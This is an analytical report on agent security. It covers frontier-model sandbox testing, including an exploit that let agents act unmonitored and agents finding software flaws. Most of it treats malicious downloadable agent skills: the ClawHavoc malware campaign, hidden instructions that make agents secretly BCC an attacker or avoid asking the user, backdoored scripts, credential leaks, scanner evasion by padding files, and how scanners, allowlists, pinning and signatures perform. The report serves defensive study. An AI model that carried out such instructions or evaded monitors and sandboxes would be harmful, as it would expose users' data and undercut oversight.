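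They also found unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI used, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic advises relying on mature tools because the standard sandboxes it used held while its custom parts failed. The flaws count against this advice, but it is still good for most companies, which are more likely to make a mistake in their own proxy than to face a team of frontier models. It may become less reliable as more attackers gain access to such models.

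OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems separately, found an exploit that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

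OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI relies on sandboxing most during training. Once people use the model for real work, it relies more on the model's alignment and other controls. This makes sense because a useful agent needs access to something outside its sandbox. The invoice agent can't do its job in a sandbox with no route to the accounting system.

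### Costs in speed and usefulness

The clearest published number comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% because commands inside it can run without approval. A developer who used to see 50 prompts would see 8. Seeing fewer prompts might make people more careful with the remaining ones, but Anthropic's figure doesn't measure that.

It is less clear how much isolation slows an agent down. Anthropic describes the Claude Code sandbox as fast and says that Cowork has to start a full virtual machine, but gives no timings for either. Isolation may also give a company more control over an agent but less visibility of it. With Cowork, security software on the user's computer can't inspect the virtual machine, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring.

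OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards for research brought "great cost and delays" but doesn't quantify them. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has questioned whether physically disconnecting AI data centres would be worth the expense, since research teams would have to work on site around the world. OpenAI chose to give its models a large stored copy of the web instead.

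The manufacturer can measure how the limits affect its own invoice processing by rerunning a month of old invoices with and without them in a test copy of the accounting system, then comparing the time per invoice and the number of correct drafts. Some suppliers send a download link instead of a PDF, and the proxy will block those links. If that affects 12 of 400 invoices, the clerk has to fetch 3% of them by hand, which seems like little extra work for keeping the agent off the open internet.

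## How often are downloaded skills malicious or unsafe?

Published figures for the share of examined skills that are malicious or unsafe range from 0.16% to 36.8%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Confirmed malicious skills made up well under 1% of the largest registries studied, but more than a tenth of ClawHub during one campaign in early 2026. Skills with careless flaws are much more common than malicious skills. These figures count listed skills, so they are little help in estimating how many companies have been harmed.

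### How a skill does harm

The invoice agent's PDF skill could do harm through its instructions, its scripts or something it downloads later.

A skill can do harm through its instructions alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe an email skill that instructed agents to add an attacker's address to the BCC field without asking or telling the user. It needed no malicious code because the agent could already send email. Another skill, for the workplace chat service Slack, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

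Attackers can hide harmful scripts in ordinary code. The same study found a near-exact copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill with three added lines, which told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an attacker. On ClawHub, the security company Koi (2026) found a working search tool with a backdoor around line 180. It opened only when someone ran a search, so a reviewer who read only the setup steps would have missed it.

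A skill can also become harmful after someone reviews it. If it tells the agent to fetch further instructions or code from a web address, whoever controls that address can change them at any time. The security company Snyk (2026) found this pattern in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in 21% of those it had confirmed as malicious. The manufacturer's audit trail would not show such a change, because the PDF skill would still be version 1.4.

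In each case the skill acts with the agent's own authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ambient authority", where a program gets every right of the process that started it without anyone granting those rights individually. Similarly, if a skill's harmful instructions tell the agent to send an email, the mail system receives what looks like an ordinary request from the invoice agent.

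Liu, Chen and colleagues emphasise the danger of instructions. Of the 632 vulnerabilities they found in malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. But a SKILL.md file can contain commands as well as prose, and the most common vulnerability was downloading and running outside code. The four patterns they class as attacks through instructions still made up 33.1% of the vulnerabilities, and a scanner that reads only code would probably miss most of these.

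### Comparison with ordinary software registries

Attackers have long planted malicious packages on npm and PyPI, where programmers download each other's JavaScript and Python code. Snyk lists several of the same tricks in skills, including harmful setup steps and names that resemble a popular product's.

Snyk also claims, mostly wrongly, that traditional packages run in isolation, unlike skills. An npm package normally runs with all the permissions of the user who runs it. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who studied 31,132 skills, list both npm packages and skills as having "full" code execution and "minimal" vetting.

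Skills differ from npm packages mainly in that an agent reads the documentation and may carry out a strange request that a programmer could ignore. The agent also decides when to load a skill, so people have fewer chances to check it.

Publishing a skill also takes little effort. Snyk reported that in early February anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish on ClawHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues compare the expertise an attacker needs to that needed to write a phishing email, although three quarters of the malicious skills they found also ran system commands or outside code.

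Malicious skills are harder to remove once they have been copied, because deleting one listing leaves the other copies in place. Developers often distribute skills by copying one another's GitHub repositories, and Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

None of this shows that skill registries have a higher share of malicious entries than npm or PyPI. These studies compare techniques, not rates, and a fair comparison of rates would have to apply the same test to both kinds of registry.

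### The ClawHavoc campaign

Attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). A much larger wave followed from 31 January to 2 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* identifies Paul McCarty as the researcher behind the report and dates its first version to 1 February. His team found the first malicious skill within minutes. Many of the payloads appeared as plain text in the opening paragraph of SKILL.md.

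OpenSourceMalware counted 386 skills from seven accounts, one of which had published 354. That account uploaded the same skill many times under slightly different names, including 28 versions of an "auto-updater". The total seems to include a few harmless skills, because the report lists three of the first 30 as not malicious.

At about the same time, Oren Yomtov of Koi had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. He checked every finding himself and identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. His checks should have removed most false alarms, but they could not reveal malicious skills that the agent had missed. Koi's post does not explain how the agent decided which skills to flag.

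The attack relied on persuading users to install malware. Someone who installed a skill for, say, summarising YouTube videos would find a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program as required. Windows users were told to download a password-protected ZIP file, which automated scanners could not look inside. Mac users were told to paste a command into the terminal, which fetched malware from the attackers' server. Part of the command was encoded, so its purpose was hard to see. Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. OpenSourceMalware examined a different file from the same server and thought it was a strain of NovaStealer.

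A sandbox for the agent may not help against this. If the invoice agent tried to install the extra program itself, its command rules and network proxy should block the installation. But if the clerk followed the instructions and pasted the command into her own terminal, it would run with her permissions, and none of the agent's restrictions would apply.

About half of the skills in the campaign were for people who trade cryptocurrency or bet on prediction markets. Another 17 claimed to connect agents to Google's mail, calendar and documents, which makes them more relevant to companies. By 16 February, when Koi updated its report, the campaign had also spread to PDF tools, so the manufacturer's employee could have found one of its skills while looking for a PDF skill.

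By then Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, a higher total at an earlier date. The two figures may count different things. For instance, some of the packages may have been versions of the same skill.

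ClawHub responded slowly at first. OpenSourceMalware contacted the registry's administrators several times, but most of the skills were still in ClawHub's GitHub repository when OpenSourceMalware updated its report. Snyk found that 8 of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub on 5 February.

ClawHub then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service (Underhill, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, 9 February 2026). According to OpenClaw, the registry automatically approves skills that the scan finds benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet", and attackers soon found a way around it. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills that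 served only as lures, sending users to convincing fake websites that hosted the malware.

### What remained on ClawHub in May

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked.

Two of the skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for traders. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May, using the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc but a new server and different malware. A third, omnicogg, used one of the original ClawHavoc servers, which was still active more than three months after its exposure. The skill's author had added 22 MB of meaningless characters to one file, since many scanners skip very large files. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly reported omnicogg in March, but it was still available to download in mid-May.

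The other two skills made money without stealing passwords. One, money-radar, advised users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on banks and brokers. Before answering, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from a website and recommend them through links that earned the skill's author a commission. The author could change the list at any time. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and later sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

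Money-radar may be a better warning for companies than the password stealers. A similar skill could, without any malware, steer a purchasing agent towards suppliers that pay the skill's author. Each order would look normal in the audit trail.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't state how many skills it examined, so the five cases don't give a rate. Palo Alto Networks also sells Koi's product for controlling such software, so it benefits when companies worry about skills. But Unit 42 published file fingerprints for the five skills, so anyone with a copy of them can check its findings.

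### Why the counts differ

The counts in the table below come from five sources. One is *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It checked ClawHub skills against a list of common security risks in applications built on language models.

| Source | Data from | Registry | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Automated scan | Skills with at least one vulnerability | 26.1% of 31,132 |
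| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Automated scan, then test runs and review by two people | Skills confirmed as malicious by their behaviour | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Koi | Around 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | Audit by an agent, with a person checking each finding | Malicious skills | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | ClawHub and skills.sh | Automated scan, with people reviewing hundreds of skills | Skills with at least one critical issue | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
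| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | Evaluation against a list of risks | "Likely malicious" skills | 49 of 2,556 (1.9%) |

The 26.1% figure is so high because it includes flaws as well as attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that their scanner can't reliably distinguish malicious code from careless code or merely dangerous patterns. They count a skill as vulnerable if it installs whatever version of a library is newest. They also count 67.4% of security-testing skills as vulnerable, but these naturally contain code for breaking into systems.

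Snyk's 13.4% is also the share of skills that a scanner flagged. People at Snyk confirmed 76 skills as malicious, or 1.9% of the total, but they reviewed only part of the collection, so there may have been more. Snyk counted 1,467 skills (36.8%) with a flaw of any severity, including some that merely read web pages written by strangers, but its headline wrongly calls these "malicious payloads". Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), gives the correct figure of 76.

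The measured share of malicious skills is much lower when researchers confirm suspected cases, even on the same registries. In December, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 5.2% of skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.16% as malicious on the same two registries. Their initial scan flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills. They ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server. Two researchers independently reviewed these and agreed that 157 were malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools, such as password managers.

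But 0.16% is probably too low, because the tests stopped after 60 seconds. When the researchers examined a tenth of the flagged skills they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. The same share across all the unconfirmed skills would add about 78 malicious skills and raise the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The paper doesn't establish how many of these were malicious. If all of them were, the overall rate would be about 4%, not counting any malicious skills the first scan missed.

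The researchers also treat the registries' removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation. This is weak support, since a cautious registry might remove any skill that a university team reports as malware.

One attacker can also account for most of the malicious skills a study finds. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, one publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills from a template, each posing as a different brand. Without that publisher, the rate would be 0.07%. Much of the gap between 11.9% and 0.16% therefore comes from where one group of attackers chose to upload its copies.

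Removals, timing and definitions also affect the reported rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, and acknowledge that malicious ones were probably overrepresented among them. The *ClawdPwned* abstract gives no date for its data. Its total of 2,556 skills is close to what ClawHub would have held without the ClawHavoc skills, so the audit may have taken place just before the main wave of those skills or just after the registry removed them. *ClawdPwned* also uses a looser definition than Koi. One of its examples, buy-anything, collects card details and makes purchases by itself, which a legitimate shopping skill might also do.

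A company's estimated risk depends heavily on which figure it uses. Someone who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious one if the rate were 0.16%, and a 92% chance if it were 11.9%. But people don't choose skills at random. Snyk warned that anyone who had recently installed a skill had a 13% chance of a critical flaw, yet its own critical-level checks found nothing in the 100 most prominent skills on skills.sh. Popularity isn't reliable protection, though, since OpenSourceMalware reported that some malicious skills had become some of the most downloaded on ClawHub.

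All these rates are also getting old. Liu, Chen and colleagues mention a later check in 2026 that found 12.6 times as many skills as their January snapshot, which would be about 1.2 million, but they do not report how many of the new ones are malicious.

### Leaked credentials

Skills can expose a company's passwords through carelessness as well as malice. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills recorded on SkillsMP by 12 February, including some no longer active. After a first scan, they ran 3,156 of them with fake credentials, both under normal conditions and with hostile text planted in what the skill read, repeating each condition three times. Three reviewers then checked the suspicious cases. The researchers found that 520 of the sampled skills (3.1%) leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose.

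Passwords or access tokens printed during debugging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. Programmers often have a script print one of these to check that it works, then forget to delete that line. In an ordinary program, the text might appear only on the programmer's screen, but an agent's harness adds the script's output to the prompt. If a skill for the accounting system printed its password, the password would go to the model provider and possibly into the company's trace. An attacker could then hide an instruction in the next invoice telling the agent to repeat the password. Keeping the password outside the sandbox would prevent this kind of leak.

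Another 107 skills contained credentials that their authors had written into the files. The victim is usually the author, but it can also be a company if an employee publishes an internal skill without removing its keys. The company then has to cancel the key, because deleting it from the original doesn't remove it from copies. Chen and colleagues still found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies after authors had deleted them from the originals.

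Chen and colleagues also claim that 89.6% of the affected skills leak credentials during normal execution. Going by their classification, the figure is probably lower, because 237 of the 520 skills leaked reliably only after reading hostile text. That is still a serious flaw in an agent that reads invoices from strangers, but such a skill would probably pass a test that used harmless invoices.

### Harm to actual companies

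None of these studies and vendor reports names a company that lost money or data because of a downloaded skill, but they do include evidence that people downloaded malicious ones. According to OpenSourceMalware, the main ClawHavoc account had almost 7,000 downloads. Paubox describes an earlier demonstration in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill on the same registry. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had downloaded it.

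Download counts are a poor measure of harm. One person may have downloaded several copies, and some downloads may have come from researchers. Users also had to follow the fake setup instructions before the malware could run. Snyk says it does not assume every malicious skill led to a successful attack.

Some incidents that researchers cite as real-world harm don't show that downloaded skills have hurt companies. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that real incidents have confirmed "ransomware delivery" through skills, but the case they cite was a demonstration by researchers at the security company Cato, who used a fake GIF maker. Liu, Chen and colleagues also state that the GTG-1002 espionage campaign used a harmless-looking skill to install a backdoor. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite the same source but describe attackers who used Claude Code with malicious MCP servers. In their account, the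 attackers ran the agent themselves, so the campaign is evidence that agents can help intruders, not that a company downloaded a bad skill.

There may have been victims even though none have been named. Password stealers are hard to notice, and a thief may use a stolen login weeks later, when nobody connects the theft with a YouTube skill on an employee's laptop. Companies also have little reason to announce such a loss. A developer who installed one of the cryptocurrency skills for personal use could have exposed work passwords stored on the same machine.

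A company can at least check whether it was affected. OpenSourceMalware published the address of the ClawHavoc server and commands for finding it in a Mac's terminal history. The manufacturer could also search its network logs for that address, which would cover Windows machines too. A match would show that a machine had contacted the server, but not what it had sent. Security vendors could run the same search across thousands of customers and publish how many had a match. That would reveal more about harm to companies than another count of listings.

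## Can screening and restriction make external skills trustworthy?

Screening alone cannot make an external skill trustworthy. In independent tests, the scanners that caught most malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones, and those with very few false alarms missed most attacks. A company gets more protection from restriction. It can admit only reviewed skills, fix each one's version, and limit what each can do when it runs.

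### What each screening method can see

A skill can steal data even if each of its files looks reasonable. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool for diagnosing remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a server. A scanner has to trace the credentials through all three files to detect the theft.

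The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which search a skill's files for suspicious text such as a dangerous command or the location of a password file. They are fast and give the same result every time. But a rule that flags any mention of the credentials file in this example would also flag a legitimate backup tool that reads the same file.

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that adds several checks to such rules, including looking for encoded data and tracing whether a script reads a password and then sends it somewhere. They tested it on 266 malicious samples of 16 types, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real skills. It caught 62% of them, including 26 of 28 that stole data, but only 5 of 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 that damaged the user's machine, for example by deleting files. A script that deletes someone's projects uses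 the same ordinary command as one that clears out temporary files, so the text alone doesn't reveal the difference. When they ran the scanner on 138,133 real skills, the ones with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools.

Antivirus checks compare files with known malware. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested VirusTotal on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that were assumed to be harmless. VirusTotal flagged 4 of the popular skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones. It caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real attackers, because most of those delivered malware that antivirus companies already knew. Of the 33 skills from real attackers that stole credentials in other ways, it caught 3.

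Antivirus vendors also don't check for some risks that matter to businesses. All 66 vendors listed on the audit page for ClawHub's *OpenClaw Enterprise* skill rated it clean. On the same page, NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, flags a risk that common business phrases could activate the skill by accident and send confidential data to OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could reasonably reject this skill even if it contains no malware.

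A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and check whether the skill's stated purpose explains what it does. This catches more attacks, but harmless skills also run commands, install programs and ask for passwords, so the model often wrongly flags them. The verdict also depends on the model. When Guo, Chen and colleagues ran their SkillProbe tool on the same 20 popular skills with eight models, one model approved 11 and two others each approved 19. Adding a small model may not help. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a small local model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged 40 of the 60.

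Some newer tools combine rule-based analysis with a model's judgement. MalSkills, built by Wang, Wang and colleagues, extracts sensitive operations such as reading a file or opening a connection, links those that handle the same data, and has a model judge the result. Removing the rule-based extraction cut the number of malicious skills it caught from 92 to 27 out of 100, and removing the model's judgement raised its false alarms from 5 to 49 out of 100 harmless skills. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar tool, SkillLite, designed for small models that a company can run on its own machines. Fixed programs collect the evidence, and the model compares it with what a skill of that kind should need.

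Chen, Ji and colleagues suggest using a fast scanner first and sending only suspicious skills to a model. This saves money, but the model never checks the malicious skills that the scanner misses. If the scanner catches 62% of malicious skills, the combination can't catch more than 62%.

Running a skill in isolation shows what it does, including what its scripts download. Guo, Jia and colleagues used this method to confirm the attacks in their collection. A coding agent loaded each skill in a container for up to six minutes, while monitoring software recorded its files, processes and connections. This worked well for attacks in code. Attacks through instructions often changed only the agent's answers, so a model had to judge from those answers whether the attack had worked. A test also misses behaviour that it doesn't trigger, which was a serious problem for the 60-second tests by Liu, Chen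 and colleagues. Wang, Wang and colleagues later ran that study's scanning software on 57 of the malicious skills the study had confirmed, and the software detected only 6.

Researchers have found ways for attackers to get malicious skills past each of these kinds of screening.

### How the scanners did in tests

The table below gives the main results, including a rerun of MalSkills reported in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which presents a competing scanner. Sentry and Tencent, which makes AI-Infra-Guard, offer scanners that use a language model. The detection rates come from the papers, and some of the false alarm rates are calculated from other figures in them.

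some of the false alarm rates follow from other figures in them.

| Scanner | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMetric | 266 malicious, 2,000 harmless | 62% | About 1% or 5% | Its authors |
| MalSkills | 100 malicious, 100 harmless | 92% | 5% | Its authors |
| MalSkills | 117 malicious, 117 harmless | 94% | About 60% | Authors of a competing scanner |
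| SkillLite | MalSkillBench | 87% | 5% | Its authors |
| SkillLite | 157 malicious from real attackers, 299 harmless | 74% | 5% | Its authors |
| Sentry, with a model | MalSkillBench | 98% | 23% | Outsiders |
| AI-Infra-Guard | MalSkillBench | 87% | 16% | Outsiders |
| VirusTotal | MalSkillBench | 22% | 0.1% | Outsiders |
| SkillProbe | 2,500 popular skills, not labelled | Not measured | Not measured | Its authors |

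SkillsMetric has two false alarm rates because its paper gives two very different figures for the share of its alarms that were correct. SkillProbe has no false alarm rate because nobody had established which of the 2,500 skills were malicious. The SkillProbe paper's claim that over 90% of popular skills failed is misleading. The tool approved 9.9% of the skills with no findings and another 59.8% despite minor findings, so it withheld full approval from only 30.4%.

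The two results for MalSkills are hard to reconcile. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, because the MalSkills team measured false alarms at 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the rerun implies 74%. The harmless skills in the rerun may have been harder to judge, or the competing team may have set the tool up badly. Each team benefits from the result it reported, so someone with no scanner of their own would have to repeat the test to settle the question.

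SkillLite's test was not fully independent either, because Wenbo Guo is an author of both SkillLite and MalSkillBench. There is more outside evidence for AI-Infra-Guard. Three teams other than Tencent tested it on several collections, and on average it caught 84 to 91% of malicious skills and flagged 16 to 24% of harmless ones. Two of those teams were promoting their own scanners, but their results are close to those of Guo, Jia and colleagues.

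Screening that works well on one collection of skills may work less well on another. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public sources of skills and trained simple programs to recognise malicious skills from their wording. The best program did well when its training and test skills came from the same sources. On new sources, it caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, apparently because it treated an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice. Two ready-made scanners flagged at most about 1% of harmless skills, but one caught only 2.5% of malicious skills and the other caught none. The researchers gave the scanners only the main instruction text and switched off the language model in one of them, SkillSpector, so both scanners could do better on complete skills.

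### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose 16 of a registry's 10,000 skills are malicious, the same 0.16% rate as in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will find about 15 of the 16, but it will also flag about 200 harmless skills. Only about 7% of its 215 alarms will be correct.

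If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Now suppose 12% of the registry is malicious, roughly the share on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign. The same scanner catches 1,140 of 1,200 malicious skills and flags 176 of 8,800 harmless ones, so 87% of its alarms are correct. The table compares this scanner with three real ones, using their results on MalSkillBench.

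| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 16 | False alarms among 9,984 harmless skills | Alarms that are right if 0.16% are malicious | Alarms that are right if 12% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed scanner | 15 | 200 | 7% | 87% |
| Sentry, with a model | 16 | 2,339 | 0.7% | 36% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 14 | 1,548 | 0.9% | 43% |
| VirusTotal | 3 | 10 | 26% | 97% |

A clean scan result, however, is less reliable in a registry with more malicious skills. With the assumed scanner, about 1 in 12,000 unflagged skills is malicious if 0.16% of all skills in the registry are malicious, but about 1 in 145 if 12% are.

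The false alarm counts for the real scanners are probably too high for a whole registry. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620, and their reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of the skills scanned. At the 5% rate from their test, there would have been about 7,500. The scanner in *From Instructions to Exploits* wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless skills in its test, but less than 3% of the 66,157 skills it scanned on ClawHub. There it raised 2,473 alarms, of which reviewers confirmed 627. Both tests used popular skills as harmless examples, and these may do more than the thousands of simple skills in a registry, and so look more suspicious. A company that mostly installs popular skills should therefore expect a false alarm rate closer to the one in the tests.

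False alarms are mainly a problem for whoever runs the registry. If checking an alarm takes half an hour, 215 alarms take about 108 hours. The manufacturer might want only 20 skills, and a person could read all of them. If a scanner flags a PDF skill, the alarm may well be false, but the manufacturer loses little by rejecting the skill if there is a good substitute.

### A company registry and human review

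A company registry works as an allowlist, since it holds copies of the skills the company has approved and the company's agents can install skills only from it. Public registries that scan uploads work more like a denylist, since they publish whatever the scanners don't catch. Wang, Wang and colleagues found 262 previously unreported malicious skills on three public registries that had their own security checks, although the registries had not yet confirmed that these were malicious.

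ClawHub seems to have become better at removing malicious skills. Of the 627 that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed in an April snapshot, only 23 were still listed on 15 July, all labelled malicious or suspicious. But removing a skill from a public registry doesn't remove it from a company's machines. With its own registry, the manufacturer would know which agents had installed a bad skill and could withdraw it from all of them.

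To add a skill, an employee would send a request to a named reviewer, who would download a copy, scan it, read it and run it on a test machine. The reviewer should be someone other than the employee. The network proxy should also block public registries, because otherwise employees could skip the review.

Manual review works well for small skills. A reviewer can probably read a SKILL.md file and one short script in an hour, and can ask why a PDF tool needs the internet. But Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the repositories behind one set of malicious skills contained more than 4,000 files on average, which made a manual audit impractical. A company could refuse any skill that its reviewer can't read in full, or have someone cut the skill down to the parts the company needs.

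None of these studies measured how many malicious skills a company's own reviewer would catch. The poor results for approval prompts are not a good guide to this, because a reviewer reads one skill carefully rather than answering dozens of prompts while doing other work. The manufacturer could measure its reviewer's catch rate by planting harmless imitations of attacks among the requests, much like the fake drafts for the clerk.

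### Fixed versions and signatures

A skill that passed review can change afterwards. Its author may publish an update, sell the project or lose control of the account, and an agent that always installs the newest version will run code that nobody at the company has seen. Pinning prevents this. The company computes a hash of every file in the approved skill, and its agents don't load the skill if any hash differs or if there is an extra file. Checking the version number isn't enough, because an author can change the files without changing the number.

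Pinning covers only the files in the folder. If the PDF script installs the newest version of a library each time it runs, or fetches instructions from a website, its behaviour can change while the hashes stay the same. Guo, Jia and colleagues describe a malicious skill called project-init that changes the agent's settings so that every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if nobody uses the skill again. The reviewer also has to pin the libraries and reject skills that download code or instructions while running.

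Pinning also delays useful updates, including security fixes, so someone has to check regularly for new versions and review them. This usually takes less time than the original review because the reviewer can read only what has changed. But a small change can be dangerous, since three added lines were enough to make the copied PowerPoint skill steal files.

A digital signature shows where a skill came from. The publisher computes the skill's hash and signs it with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. If someone replaces the PDF script on the way to the manufacturer, the check fails.

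A signature shows whose key signed a skill and that the skill hasn't changed since, but not that it is safe. The attackers behind ClawHavoc could have signed every one of their skills with their own key, and the signatures would have been valid. An honest publisher can sign a skill that contains a careless flaw, and a thief who steals the publisher's key can sign anything. Signatures are still useful if the company has a reason to trust the publisher. The manufacturer can also review skills, sign them with its own key, and have its agents load only skills with that signature. This would prove that someone approved the skill, though the reviewer may have missed something.

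### Declared permissions at run time

Screening is meant to predict whether the capabilities in a skill's code, C(*s*), lie within those it declares, D(*s*). A company can instead enforce the declaration when the skill runs. If a sandbox allows only the capabilities in D(*s*), the skill can't use any others in its code.

The declaration has to be narrow. A malicious skill could accurately declare that it reads all files and connects to any server, and enforcing that declaration would achieve nothing. The reviewer should therefore compare the declared access with what the task needs, and the company should set the final limits. The format's "allowed-tools" field doesn't set these limits, because it only approves tools in advance.

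Scripts are easier to limit than instructions. The operating system can apply rules to the process that runs the PDF script, but an email the agent sends because of instructions in SKILL.md looks like any other email from the agent. The company can reduce this problem by giving each skill its own session with only the tools it needs.

A skill can also do harm within its permissions. The PDF script is supposed to return the text of an invoice, so it could return a false account number without opening a network connection. Combinations of skills create a similar problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues found 75,373 risky links among 499 popular skills, but a link means only that two skills share a type of risk, not that anyone has carried out a successful attack with them.

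### Should a company ban external skills?

The case for banning external skills is that a ban requires no scanner, reviewer or judgement about strangers' code. Scanners do worst on unfamiliar skills, and the damage from one stolen password could far outweigh a skill's benefits. Many skills are also short enough that a company could write its own.

Whether a ban makes sense for a particular skill depends on what the alternative costs. If a company saves *V* by using the external skill, and a malicious one would cost it *L*, then the skill is worth admitting only if the chance that it is malicious is below

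*V* / *L*.

Suppose a malicious PDF skill would cost the manufacturer €200,000, and writing its own version would cost €1,000 more than reviewing an external one. Using the external skill then makes financial sense only if the chance that it is malicious is below 0.5%. With the assumed scanner, an unflagged skill has about a 0.01% chance of being malicious if it comes from the registry with 0.16% malicious skills, and about a 0.7% chance if it comes from the one with 12%, so only the first meets the threshold. For a complicated skill that would cost €20,000 to replace, the threshold is 10%, and both would meet it. These figures leave out human review and run-time limits, which should lower both the chance of admitting a malicious skill and the damage it could do.

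A ban also removes less risk than it seems to. Employees write careless skills too. An agent without a PDF skill may write its own script and install a library from PyPI, which also hosts malicious packages. Some employees may also ignore the ban, as with a ban on agents.

The best alternative to a complete ban on external skills is to block direct installation from public registries but admit reviewed copies through the company's own registry. This keeps most of the ban's protection while allowing skills that are worth the work of reviewing. A complete ban is reasonable for a company that has nobody able to review code, or for agents whose mistakes would be extremely expensive.

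### The invoice agent's PDF skill

The manufacturer should remove the PDF skill that the employee installed, since nobody reviewed it and the ClawHavoc campaign included PDF tools. It should keep a copy for examination and search its logs for connections to the campaign's server. If it finds any, or if the reviewer finds malicious code in the copy, it should also replace every password that was on the machine.

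The agent still has to read invoices, but it only needs to extract text, not fill in forms or edit documents. A developer can write a short script for that or cut down a known publisher's skill, such as Anthropic's. Writing the script is probably better if it takes no more than a day or two. Either way, someone else should review the result, pin its files and libraries, and add it to the company registry.

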